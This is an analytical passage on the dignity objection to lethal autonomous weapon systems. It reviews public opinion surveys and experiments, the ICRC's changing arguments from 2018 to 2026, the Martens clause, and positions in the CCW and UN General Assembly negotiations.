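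*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that people with military ties opposed these weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most, even though such weapons could keep troops out of danger. A sample of 1,000 Americans can't include many active-duty troops, so this result needs confirming with a larger group.

The polling company Ipsos has asked similar questions about AWS in many countries. It found 56% of respondents opposed in January 2017 and 61% in December 2018, when the survey covered 26 countries. Opposition was almost the same in the next survey, announced in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), with 41.9% strongly opposed and 19.4% somewhat opposed. Ipsos interviewed 20,505 adults in 28 countries for that survey, according to its *Global Survey Highlights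 Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*.

Opposition varied widely between countries, from 76% in Sweden and 73% in Turkey to India, where supporters outnumbered opponents, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*. In 2018, support had been 50% in India and 41% in Israel. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Indian sample leaves out many poorer people. Even so, a convention against killing by robot may be much weaker in some societies than in others. Opposition also rose with age, from 54% among people aged 18 to 35 to 68% among those aged 50 to 64. If that is because younger people grew up with more machines, opposition may fade, as Sparrow feared it could.

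These polls are dated. Ipsos finished the last of them more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. More recent surveys suggest that opinion is less hostile, though they ask different questions. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing "AI-enabled weapons", and 48% opposed it while 39% supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). That category is much wider than AWS because it includes weapons that use AI but leave the choice of target to a person.

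The largest recent study is *Beyond Killer Robots*, for which Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They also rated how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

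| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death | Rating of the autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |

People in every country strongly agreed with the principle, yet the average rating of the system fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The wording may partly explain this. "Enemy units" could mean tanks or drones, and defending against an attack sounds better than hunting people. An offensive anti-personnel AWS would probably get lower ratings. Still, the autonomous system was the least popular of six military uses of AI in all nine countries, so people do seem to care about lethal force without human control.

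Belief in the benefits of AI also predicted ratings of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition to such weapons did. This is odd if the weapons break a convention of respect, since people can see that sacking someone by text is rude without having an opinion about the economic benefits of text messaging.

There is good evidence that many people object to AWS, at least when asked about them in general terms. "Revulsion" seems too strong a word for ratings close to the middle of the scale. The people most likely to face these weapons are largely missing from the evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* did not cover Ukraine or any other active conflict zone, and surveys of Americans don't show whether people living under drone attack would find it worse if no pilot had chosen them as targets.

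### What happens when the machine performs as well or better

In a 2016 article in the journal Research & Politics, Horowitz tested how firm the opposition was by repeating a version of Carpenter's question and giving some respondents extra information about the circumstances. Support for developing AWS rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when they would protect American troops. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a later talk that people's moral qualms go away once adversaries have the technology.

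Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) criticises this experiment because the added conditions all favoured the weapons. If Horowitz had told people that the weapons might fall into the hands of terrorists, for example, opposition might have grown. This is a fair criticism of the claim that opposition is weaker than it first appeared, but the experiment still shows that many people's opposition isn't absolute.

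In Gallup's poll, American support for building AI-enabled weapons rose from 39% to 53% when the question supposed that another country was building them. But the question was about developing the weapons, and someone could want their country to have a weapon as a deterrent and still think that using it would degrade the people it killed.

None of these conditions resembles the matched case, in which the AWS has no advantage. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, came much closer. It reports an experiment with 999 American adults in June 2022. Respondents read about a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander had to choose between a drone whose remote pilot would select the target and one whose computer program would. The researchers randomly varied what respondents learned about the risk of mistaking civilians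 for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

With no information about the risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the autonomous drone in one group with the odds in another. Starting from 7%, these imply roughly the following shares:

| What respondents learned about the risk | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
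|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| The risk is equal | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| It is slightly higher with the remote pilot | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| It is much higher with the remote pilot | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

When the risks were equal, almost nine in ten still preferred the human pilot. This is the best evidence that the attitude persists when the two options are roughly matched, but it has two weaknesses. First, some respondents may not have believed that the risks were equal. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who received no risk figures estimated the risk, on average, at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot. Second, the main analysis used a choice between two drones, so someone with a very slight preference for the pilot counted the same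 as someone who found the machine repugnant.

The remaining groups' responses give more evidence of how strong the preference is. Most people chose the machine when it had a modest advantage in accuracy. They seem to give symbolic reasons some weight, but less than they give a small extra risk to civilians. About a third still chose the pilot when that meant a much higher risk. They may hold something like an absolute objection, or they may have distrusted the figures.

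This doesn't refute Sparrow, because a person can think that killing by robot is an insult and still think it better to insult an insurgent than to kill a villager. But it does suggest that most Americans don't treat the convention, if there is one, like the rule against mutilating corpses. A useful follow-up would run the same experiment with mutilation in place of the drone to see how many people would accept it to protect civilians.

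*Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) offers a partial comparison. Herzog asked Americans about military strikes in which the weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths varied at random. Expected civilian deaths had the largest effect on support. But people also strongly preferred some types of weapon to others, even when the strike's other features changed. Apparently people can have a real aversion to a weapon and still care more about how many civilians die.

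*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, reports a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier American results probably don't depend on respondents' hostility to terrorists. Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others, as in the nine-country survey.

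### Whether people object because of disrespect

The figure that seems most helpful to Sparrow comes from the survey Human Rights Watch published in 2021. Ipsos asked opponents of AWS what concerned them, and 66.2% chose the answer that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Since 61.3% of all respondents opposed the weapons, this comes to about 41% of everyone surveyed.

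That 41% may understate how many people accept the principle, because Ipsos put the question only to opponents. Agreement was much more widespread in the nine-country survey, which asked everyone. But neither survey measures a belief about disrespect, since someone might think machines should not be allowed to kill because nobody can punish a machine, or because only God and human beings may take life. Ipsos also let opponents choose several answers, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% that they might fail technically, so many of the people who spoke of a moral line must have had practical worries too.

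People's own words are better evidence of their reasons than choices from a pollster's list, which can suggest reasons they hadn't thought of. In 2013, Carpenter asked respondents to explain their answers, as she describes on the politics site Good Authority. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Arkin's case for the weapons, by contrast, depends on sparing civilians.

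In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, most respondents who preferred the piloted drone when they had no information about risk gave reasons to do with mistakes. Some gave moral reasons. One said that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands", and another said that humans have compassion and computers don't. These remarks are close to the deliberation argument, but nobody clearly linked them to the dignity of the person killed.

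The researchers also asked 1,037 Americans about dignity directly. While 41% thought it less ethical for the computer program to kill someone than for the remote pilot to do it, 71% saw no difference between the drones when it came to human dignity. So at least some people who thought the machine was morally worse did not think it was worse for the victim's dignity.

This is awkward for Sparrow but not decisive. People may have taken "dignity" to mean dying peacefully or without mutilation, in which case death by missile is equally undignified whether a person or a machine sends it. They might have answered differently if asked about contempt or insult.

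A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether a machine that carried out prison executions without human involvement would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But this link is weak evidence about their reasons, because anyone who thinks only humans should kill humans will tend to prefer the human pilot, whether or not they are thinking about dignity.

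*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with Americans. The degree of autonomy had little effect on trust in the system's reliability, but as it increased, people had less interpersonal trust in the system, which is roughly the trust we place in another person. They also put less blame on the operator when a mistake killed civilians. People seem to react to something besides the risk of error, because if they objected only to expected mistakes, greater autonomy should have made them doubt the weapon's reliability. The reason could equally be the missing relation that Sparrow describes or doubt about who would answer for the deaths.

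Campaigners also say that AWS dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, notes that researchers had not tested whether such technologies shape public support for force by dehumanising the people attacked. He and his colleagues have designed an experiment for Americans and Israelis that varies how words or pictures present the target and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. This should show whether dehumanising a target makes people more willing to support a strike, but not whether they regard the machine's decision as an insult to the target.

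A survey could test Sparrow's claim more directly by describing the matched case and asking whether either strike shows contempt for the man it kills. It could then ask people to imagine that the man is their brother and say whether they would feel he had been treated worse if a machine had selected him. It should also ask what they think most other people would say, to distinguish a convention from a common private opinion. If most people in several countries, including countries at war, saw contempt only in the machine's strike, Sparrow would have the evidence he needs. Existing data support the claims that many people object to AWS and that most Americans prefer a human pilot when the risks are equal, but not the claim that they object because they think the machine shows disrespect.

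## How the Red Cross has used the dignity argument

Since 2018, the ICRC has used a version of the argument that AWS insult their victims, although surveys don't show that people object to the weapons for this reason. It has never relied on that argument alone, and its recent proposals to governments rest mainly on the law.

### The 2018 report

In August 2017 the ICRC held a two-day meeting in Geneva with independent experts, including Sparrow and Leveringhaus. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) summarises the discussion and gives the ICRC's own conclusions. The ICRC thought that objections that don't depend on the limits of technology might be the most interesting for policy, because it is hard to predict how the technology will develop.

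The dignity objection holds that how a person dies matters as well as whether he dies, including how he was selected as a target. Earlier debates about weapons had focused on their effects. The ICRC wrote that with autonomous weapons, people are also concerned about the process, and about what this method of using force reveals about "the underlying attitude to human life, to human dignity". It considered this especially relevant to the relationship between combatants.

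The ICRC discusses this objection under the heading of dignity, but it is an expressive objection because it concerns the attitude behind an attack rather than the damage the attack does. The word "reveal" suggests that using an AWS is evidence of a bad attitude, though it is weak evidence at best. But the ICRC also says that keeping human agency in a decision to use force acknowledges humanity in that decision. This suggests a stronger version of the objection, that an attack with too little human agency fails to treat its target as a human being, whatever the commander feels.

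The report links dignity to agency and responsibility roughly as follows:

1. To take moral responsibility for an attack, a person must be able to justify it, and not merely explain what caused it.
2. She can justify it only if her intention is closely connected to that particular attack.
3. The user of an AWS intends only that it should attack whatever fits a description, within some area and period.
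4. So her agency and responsibility are weaker, and the attack does not properly acknowledge the humanity of the person it kills.

The ICRC illustrates the third step with vehicles. Someone who chooses a target orders an attack on a specific armoured vehicle at a particular street corner at that moment, whereas the user of an AWS orders an attack on any armoured vehicle with a certain signature, within an area of several square kilometres, during the next few minutes or hours. If the weapon targets people, we can say afterwards that matching the signature caused a man's death, but the ICRC doubts that we can also give a reason for attacking him in those circumstances.

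The commander can still give the military reason for her attack, and an officer who shells a trench can say no more than that about any one man in it. So the argument depends on how close the connection in the second step has to be, which the ICRC acknowledged was an open question. It noted that a weapon that flies for ten minutes leaves much less uncertainty than one that circles for two days. If closeness is a matter of degree, an AWS that a commander sends for ten minutes against a trench she has been watching might preserve enough human agency. In 2018 the ICRC concluded only that concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity would "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel AWS.

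In the report, the ICRC also responds to the argument that AWS might spare civilians. It says that such claims are contentious and depend on the context, whereas the loss of dignity is more of a universal concern. This response is weak, because a wrong that occurs in every attack can still be less serious than one that occurs in a few. The families of civilians whom AWS would have spared would presumably consider the loss of dignity less serious than those deaths.

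### The 2021 position

The ICRC had previously left open whether limits on AWS should take the form of law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 it called for binding rules that would prohibit two kinds of AWS and restrict the rest (ICRC 2021). One prohibition would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. The ICRC based this second prohibition on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the need to uphold the IHL rules that protect civilians and combatants *hors de combat*.

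In a background paper, the ICRC argues on ethical grounds that without effective human deliberation, nobody makes a morally responsible decision or recognises the dignity of the people under attack. Nor can anyone show restraint by sparing someone whom the law allows them to kill. The ICRC adds that a target profile reduces human life to sensor data, so that killing becomes "death by algorithm". It therefore relies on both the deliberation argument and the data argument, and has to answer the objections to each.

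The ICRC also replies to the claim that AWS would obey the law better than people do. It thinks comparing people with machines is a mistake, because people have to apply the law whichever weapon they use. It would instead compare people who use weapons against targets they choose with people who use AWS against targets they don't specifically choose. That seems right, but the ICRC also says that AWS make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, and that their greater generality makes them less precise. This doesn't follow from the comparison. An exhausted soldier can choose a specific man and be wrong about who he is, and a commander with a good enough AWS might make fewer such mistakes.

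Because the ICRC expects AWS to endanger civilians more than other weapons do, its two grounds for a ban do not conflict. It therefore never has to say whether it would still want the ban if the weapons saved civilian lives.

### Soldiers on foot and soldiers in vehicles

The ICRC would still let armies use AWS, within limits, against "military objectives by nature", meaning objects whose military character is fairly stable. Its examples include tanks, warships and armoured personnel carriers. Under these rules, an army could use an AWS to attack a carrier with ten soldiers inside, but not to attack those soldiers after they had climbed out.

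This makes sense as a way to avoid unlawful attacks, since an enemy troop carrier will almost certainly still be a lawful target when the weapon reaches it, whereas a soldier on foot may surrender or collapse from his wounds within seconds. It is harder to justify on grounds of dignity, because if people have a right to a human decision about their deaths, the soldiers in the carrier have it too. The objection to reducing people to data fits the rule better, since the target profile describes the vehicle and not the soldiers. However, the soldiers still die because a machine selected their vehicle, and it is not obvious that this shows them more respect.

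The ICRC was aware of the difficulty in 2021, when it wrote that most people agree an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies, but don't always say whether this should rule out all AWS, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. The ICRC itself thinks the ethical concerns apply to any AWS that endangers people and are most acute when people are the targets. This is a reason to ban anti-personnel AWS first, but the legal argument is a much better reason to limit the ban to them.

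### How the reasons changed

The ICRC has since defended the ban in several documents. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* appeared in March 2024, and its position paper on AWS and IHL followed in October 2025. An updated edition of the position paper, with an executive summary, was on the ICRC's website by March 2026. In June 2026 the ICRC published an advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

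The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes changes to the group's draft report. Governments use the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss autonomous weapons systems (AWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons.

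| Document | Legal and practical grounds for the ban | Ethical grounds for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, May 2021 | Risk of attacks on protected people | Loss of agency, responsibility and dignity |
| ICRC, March 2024 | Risk of breaking IHL | Loss of agency and dignity |
| ICRC, October 2025 | Risk of breaking IHL | "Unacceptability", without further explanation |
| ICRC, June 2026 | "Unacceptable risk" of breaking IHL | A general line about delegating life-and-death decisions |
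| ICRC, August 2026 | Risk of breaking IHL and human rights law, and of the weapons spreading | A general mention of ethical concerns |

The 2025 position paper puts both ethical concerns and the Martens clause outside its scope, but the ICRC adds that states must address the ethical concerns as well as meet their legal obligations. On its web page summarising the paper, the ICRC still says that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes "the moral agency of the users" and the dignity of the people against whom they use force.

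The paper and the web page are hard to reconcile. In the paper, the ICRC objects to the idea that an AWS makes a "decision", because a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It has to say this because IHL holds people accountable, not machines. But on the web page it says that people delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and its dignity argument depends on that claim. The two statements could be consistent if a person decides to attack and the machine determines who dies. But Leveringhaus describes an AWS strike in the same way, and he doubts that leaving the choice of who dies to a machine violates anyone's dignity.

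The ICRC complains in the working paper that the draft contains no ban on AWS that target people. It proposes adding one as paragraph 35 bis, which would forbid states in all circumstances to develop or use a lethal AWS that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The ICRC proposed almost the same definition in 2024 and said then that killing people through a machine process would undermine their dignity, but the working paper doesn't mention dignity.

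It gives three other reasons. The first is that anti-personnel AWS would probably break IHL by attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. They might also break the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC had explained in 2025 that a swarm of AWS unable to recognise surrender could break this rule.

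Another reason the Red Cross gives is that police and security forces might adopt the weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. This concern is close to the deliberation argument, which is strongest in policing because a suspect, unlike a combatant, has a right to an individual judgement about whether he needs to die. The concern therefore supports keeping autonomous weapons away from the police, but it supports a ban in war only because weapons built for armies tend to reach other users.

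The ICRC's remaining reason is that states, armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire and misuse the weapons.

None of these reasons counts against the AWS strike in the matched case. If the ban rests only on the working paper's reasons, it is a precaution against harm, and states could reconsider it if the weapons became reliable and stayed in responsible hands.

### Why dignity dropped out

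The ICRC may have chosen arguments to suit its audience. Blanchard (2024), in *The road less travelled*, explains why ethical arguments do badly at the GGE. The CCW is an instrument of IHL, and the group's mandate requires legal, military and technological expertise but not ethical expertise. The guiding principles the group adopted in 2019 mention ethics only in the preamble. Delegates often raised ethical points through the phrase "meaningful human control", which also had a legal use but had become much less prominent by 2024. Blanchard adds that delegates often treat ethics as a rival set of rules and so become wary of it.

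The ICRC's behaviour elsewhere fits this explanation. When the UN explicitly asked for views on ethical challenges in 2024, the ICRC responded with the dignity argument. According to the ICRC, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told a conference the following month that AWS which target people must be banned because "the ethical risks are too stark" and the potential harm to protected people is too high. In August 2026, the month of the working paper, Spoljaric joined the UN Secretary-General in calling the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

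Alternatively, the ICRC may have concluded that dignity can't justify the ban on its own. It has always paired dignity with the risk of unlawful attacks, and it distinguishes soldiers from vehicles as the legal argument would. In the 2024 submission, the ICRC says that its work on regulating weapons is "always driven by an 'effects-based' approach", meaning it considers a weapon's actual or foreseeable effects on civilians and combatants. That is hard to reconcile with the dignity objection, which concerns how a target is selected and would apply even if the effects were identical.

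None of these documents explains why the working paper leaves dignity out. The closest the ICRC comes to an answer is in the same submission, where it describes the risk of breaking IHL and then writes that a ban is "also required" because killing by machine is ethically unacceptable. Taken literally, this means that the ethical ground would require a ban even if the legal risk disappeared. So the ICRC probably still believes that dignity is a sufficient reason for a ban, and the working paper's audience is the likelier explanation for the omission. The ICRC has not shown that dignity is a sufficient reason, or said what it would do if the ethical and legal grounds conflicted.

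The ICRC's public language in November 2026 doesn't show whether its concern is legality or moral agency. Its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), has "meaningful human control" in its title, and the phrase can refer to either. A commander needs control to keep her attacks lawful, and the ICRC held in 2018 that she also needs it to preserve her moral agency.

### Whether the Martens clause binds

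The Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, is the most likely way for dignity to have legal force without a new treaty. The clause dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The ICRC notes that people disagree about whether it sets a binding standard for weapons or only gives ethical guidance. Either way, the ICRC holds that the clause stops states from assuming that whatever the treaties don't forbid is allowed.

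Sparrow, writing on the ICRC's blog in 2017, separates three interpretations:

- **Narrow.** The clause only confirms that customary law still applies, meaning the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. Powerful states have typically preferred this reading.
- **Moderate.** The clause can help people interpret existing treaties, but it can't support a specific prohibition by itself.
- **Broad.** Humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, so a practice can be illegal because it violates them.

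*Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes much the same disagreement among experts and argues that states should ban the weapons to comply with the clause. AWS could already be illegal for violating dignity only if the clause is read broadly. But a new treaty doesn't depend on that reading, because states may agree to ban a weapon for any reason. The ICRC asks for such a treaty and suggests repeating the clause in the preamble, as a link between ethics and IHL.

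Sparrow favours something like the broad reading. He points out that the clause most naturally reads as naming public conscience as one source of law, which makes the narrow reading awkward. Critics of the broad reading usually object that nobody can tell what public conscience dictates, and Sparrow agrees that the obvious ways of finding out fail. No one has a reliable way to survey the whole world, answers change with the wording of the question, and few people know much about AWS. Opinion can also shift quickly, which would leave the law uncertain. Consulting experts instead would be no better, since many are citizens of the countries developing the weapons and have close ties to the military.

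Sparrow's solution is to distinguish "the conscience of the public", a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. In a debate they have to give reasons that might persuade others, which pushes them to consider the common good as well as their own interests. Sparrow thinks these conclusions could plausibly serve as a source of law, but he doesn't claim in the post to have shown that they would forbid AWS.

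Sparrow's account of public conscience as the conclusion of a public debate is more attractive than an opinion poll, but it does little to support his own argument from convention. A convention of respect can bind people who have no reason for it beyond the fact that they share it, whereas a conclusion of public debate needs reasons. If most people felt that killing by robot was degrading but could not say why, there might be a convention against it, but their view would not yet count as a verdict of public conscience in Sparrow's sense. Anyone who wants to use the Martens clause in this way must first win the argument about dignity. It is also unclear who could declare the debate over, which a court would need to know before treating the result as law.

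### Blinding lasers and landmines

The ICRC often cites two earlier bans as precedents. One is the protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which the parties to the CCW adopted in 1995. The ICRC had appealed to the "conscience of humanity" and welcomed the protocol as a "victory of civilization over barbarity". The moral language helped, but so did armed forces' worries about their own soldiers' eyes. States banned these lasers before anyone had used them widely, and the ICRC wants them to do the same with anti-personnel AWS.

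The ban on anti-personnel mines took longer. States agreed on restrictions in 1980 and added stricter requirements in 1996, such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty banning the mines altogether. The treaty covers mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles, the same distinction as in the ICRC's proposal on AWS. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" in paragraph 35 bis also follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

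The bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines are good precedents for acting early and for protecting people more strictly than objects, but they are poor precedents for a ban based on dignity, because both rested on what the weapons do to people. Lasers would have blinded soldiers for life, and mines were killing and maiming civilians. The 2018 report itself contrasts AWS with earlier weapons on this point. Blanchard likewise finds that ethical concerns have often prompted new limits on weapons, but that diplomats usually translate those concerns into questions about indiscriminate effects, unnecessary suffering or security once formal negotiations begin. He thinks AWS are unusual because the ethical concerns have remained a separate topic.

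The laser ban gives the dignity objection some support. An army may kill an enemy soldier but may not use a laser weapon designed to blind him permanently, so under existing law someone who is liable to be killed keeps a claim against certain kinds of treatment. But a blinded soldier has to live with his injury, whereas the man in the matched case suffers exactly what he would have suffered if the pilot had chosen him. A treaty that banned the AWS strike for the sake of his dignity would protect him from something that neither the laser ban nor the mine ban was written to prevent.

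## Dignity in the UN negotiations and in state positions

Only governments can adopt the treaty the ICRC wants. They have discussed such a treaty mainly under the CCW, where a single state can block a decision. The dignity objection reached the UN early, but it has had very little effect on the texts governments have drafted there.

### From human rights to the law of war

Christof Heyns put the objection on the UN's agenda in May 2013, when he presented his report to the Human Rights Council. He was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings. He asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of the weapons until they had agreed on international rules. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer credit Heyns with first raising the objection that AWS violate dignity no matter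 how well they distinguish civilians from combatants. But Heyns also stressed the rules of distinction and proportionality, which he doubted machines could follow. Governments could therefore take up his concern about AWS without accepting his argument about dignity.

The discussion soon moved to the CCW, where governments held informal meetings from 2014 and set up the GGE in 2016. The move made the dignity argument harder to use. Dignity is a founding idea of human rights law and appears in the preambles of the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the CCW belongs to IHL. A diplomat who argues there that an AWS violates an enemy soldier's dignity has to explain why the law should forbid a killing that it now permits. In August 2018 the group drew up ten possible guiding principles. Five of them were legal, and none mentioned dignity, as Rosert and Sauer point out.

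### How the consensus rule filters arguments

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, with or without a good reason. An argument that persuades almost every government can therefore be missing from the agreed text, which makes the text poor evidence of what most governments believe.

Negotiators respond by looking for wording that everyone has already accepted. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, did this openly on 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished its work. He deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing the weapons, among other things, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He rewrote another paragraph to match the CCW's preamble, which every party had agreed to. The United Nations' *Group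 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, includes his explanation of both changes.

Arguments from IHL have an advantage in the negotiations. Every party already accepts that its weapons must comply with IHL, so repeating the point commits no one to anything new. A rule based on dignity would forbid some attacks that IHL allows, and at least one government had ruled out any new duties. On 4 September, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

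The rule also affects what supporters of a ban ask for. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for a prohibition on AWS that target people, and mentioned algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity among the risks. By 1 September, the organisation still wanted the prohibition but told states that it could "wait for negotiations". Its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged them to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. In August, the ICRC similarly called its proposed ban indispensable to any future treaty but said the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating one.

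That was sensible, since one veto could block the whole text. But it also meant governments didn't have to explain in public why they would refuse to ban AWS that target people.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a way around the veto under Article 8 of the CCW. A state can write to the UN Secretary-General to propose negotiating a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, which now means at least 65, the Secretary-General must call a conference, and states outside the CCW can also attend. Panama suggested in September 2026 that the parties explore this option.

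### What governments say

A few governments treat dignity, or something close to it, as a reason for a ban. The Holy See, a party to the CCW, is the clearest case. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity depends on people keeping proper control over the choices AI makes. In April 2018 the African Group told the GGE that letting machines decide who lives or dies was inhumane and against public conscience. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, made a similar appeal at a conference in Vienna in April 2024.

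These are short versions of the deliberation argument, and they don't explain why a lawful target has a right to a human decision.

Austria argues differently inside the CCW. In September 2026 diplomats met to prepare for the Seventh Review Conference in November, where the CCW's parties would decide what to do next. Austria's delegate asked for treaty negotiations because the technology was changing fast and differing national interpretations could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The delegate also said that humans must always remain in control, but did not mention dignity. Austria may have chosen reasons that other delegations were more likely to accept.

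More governments mention ethics without calling for a prohibition on ethical grounds. At a GGE session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Finland supported including the Martens clause because both ethical considerations and IHL are relevant to assessing AWS. In September 2026, Portugal said that the ethical and legal framework for military AI was lacking or unclear. In a joint paper published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft praised it mainly for upholding international law and human responsibility.

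Other governments reject binding rules, or doubt that they are needed. In a statement printed in Arms Control Today, the United States said in April 2018 that IHL was a "robust and appropriate framework" and that autonomy could help armies follow it. In September 2026 Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that AWS could significantly reduce the harm that weapons do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that two EU diplomats named Israel among the countries that resisted binding rules that November.

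| Government | Date | Position on new rules | Use of dignity or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See | June 2024 | Ban the weapons | Dignity requires human control |
| Austria | September 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | None in its CCW statement |
| Panama | September 2026 | Negotiate a protocol with specific prohibitions | Regretted that ethical considerations were missing from the GGE's report |
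| Finland | 2025 | Supported the draft's section on IHL | A reason to include the Martens clause |
| India | September 2026 | Keep deliberating | None; warned against stigmatising new technology |
| Russia | September 2026 | No new restrictions | None; stressed humanitarian benefits |
| United States | November 2026 | Optional guidelines | None reported |
| Israel | November 2026 | Resisted binding rules | None reported |

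Russia and the United States are in effect using Arkin's argument, which doesn't answer an objection of principle. Neither government addressed the dignity objection in these statements, and under the consensus rule they had no reason to.

The United States came closest to the issue in March 2026, when it refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. The wording also matters for dignity, because a commander can use judgement and care when she launches an AWS and have no control over whom it then selects. The American phrase would therefore allow what defenders of the deliberation argument object to. They might not accept "control" either, because a commander can control an AWS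 by limiting its area and flying time without deciding anything about the people it finds there.

India's warning about stigma is aimed at a strategy that appears in the academic literature. Sparrow wants states to strengthen the shared feeling that killing by robot is shameful, and Rosert and Sauer also write about stigmatising AWS. A government that expects to need these weapons has reason to resist the stigma before using them becomes embarrassing.

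### The General Assembly and the joint appeals

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so supporters of new rules can pass resolutions there that a single state could block in the CCW. The resolutions are not binding. The first, resolution 78/241 of December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with India and Russia among the four. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the challenges that AWS raise, including ethical ones. Resolution 79/62, a year later, passed by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York in 2025.

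In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly lists concerns such as a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups. It also recognises that new technologies could help "to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". Both passages are about outcomes, and the second is a cautious version of Arkin's claim. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but sponsors still have a reason to include wording that appeals to both sides, because they want as many votes as possible.

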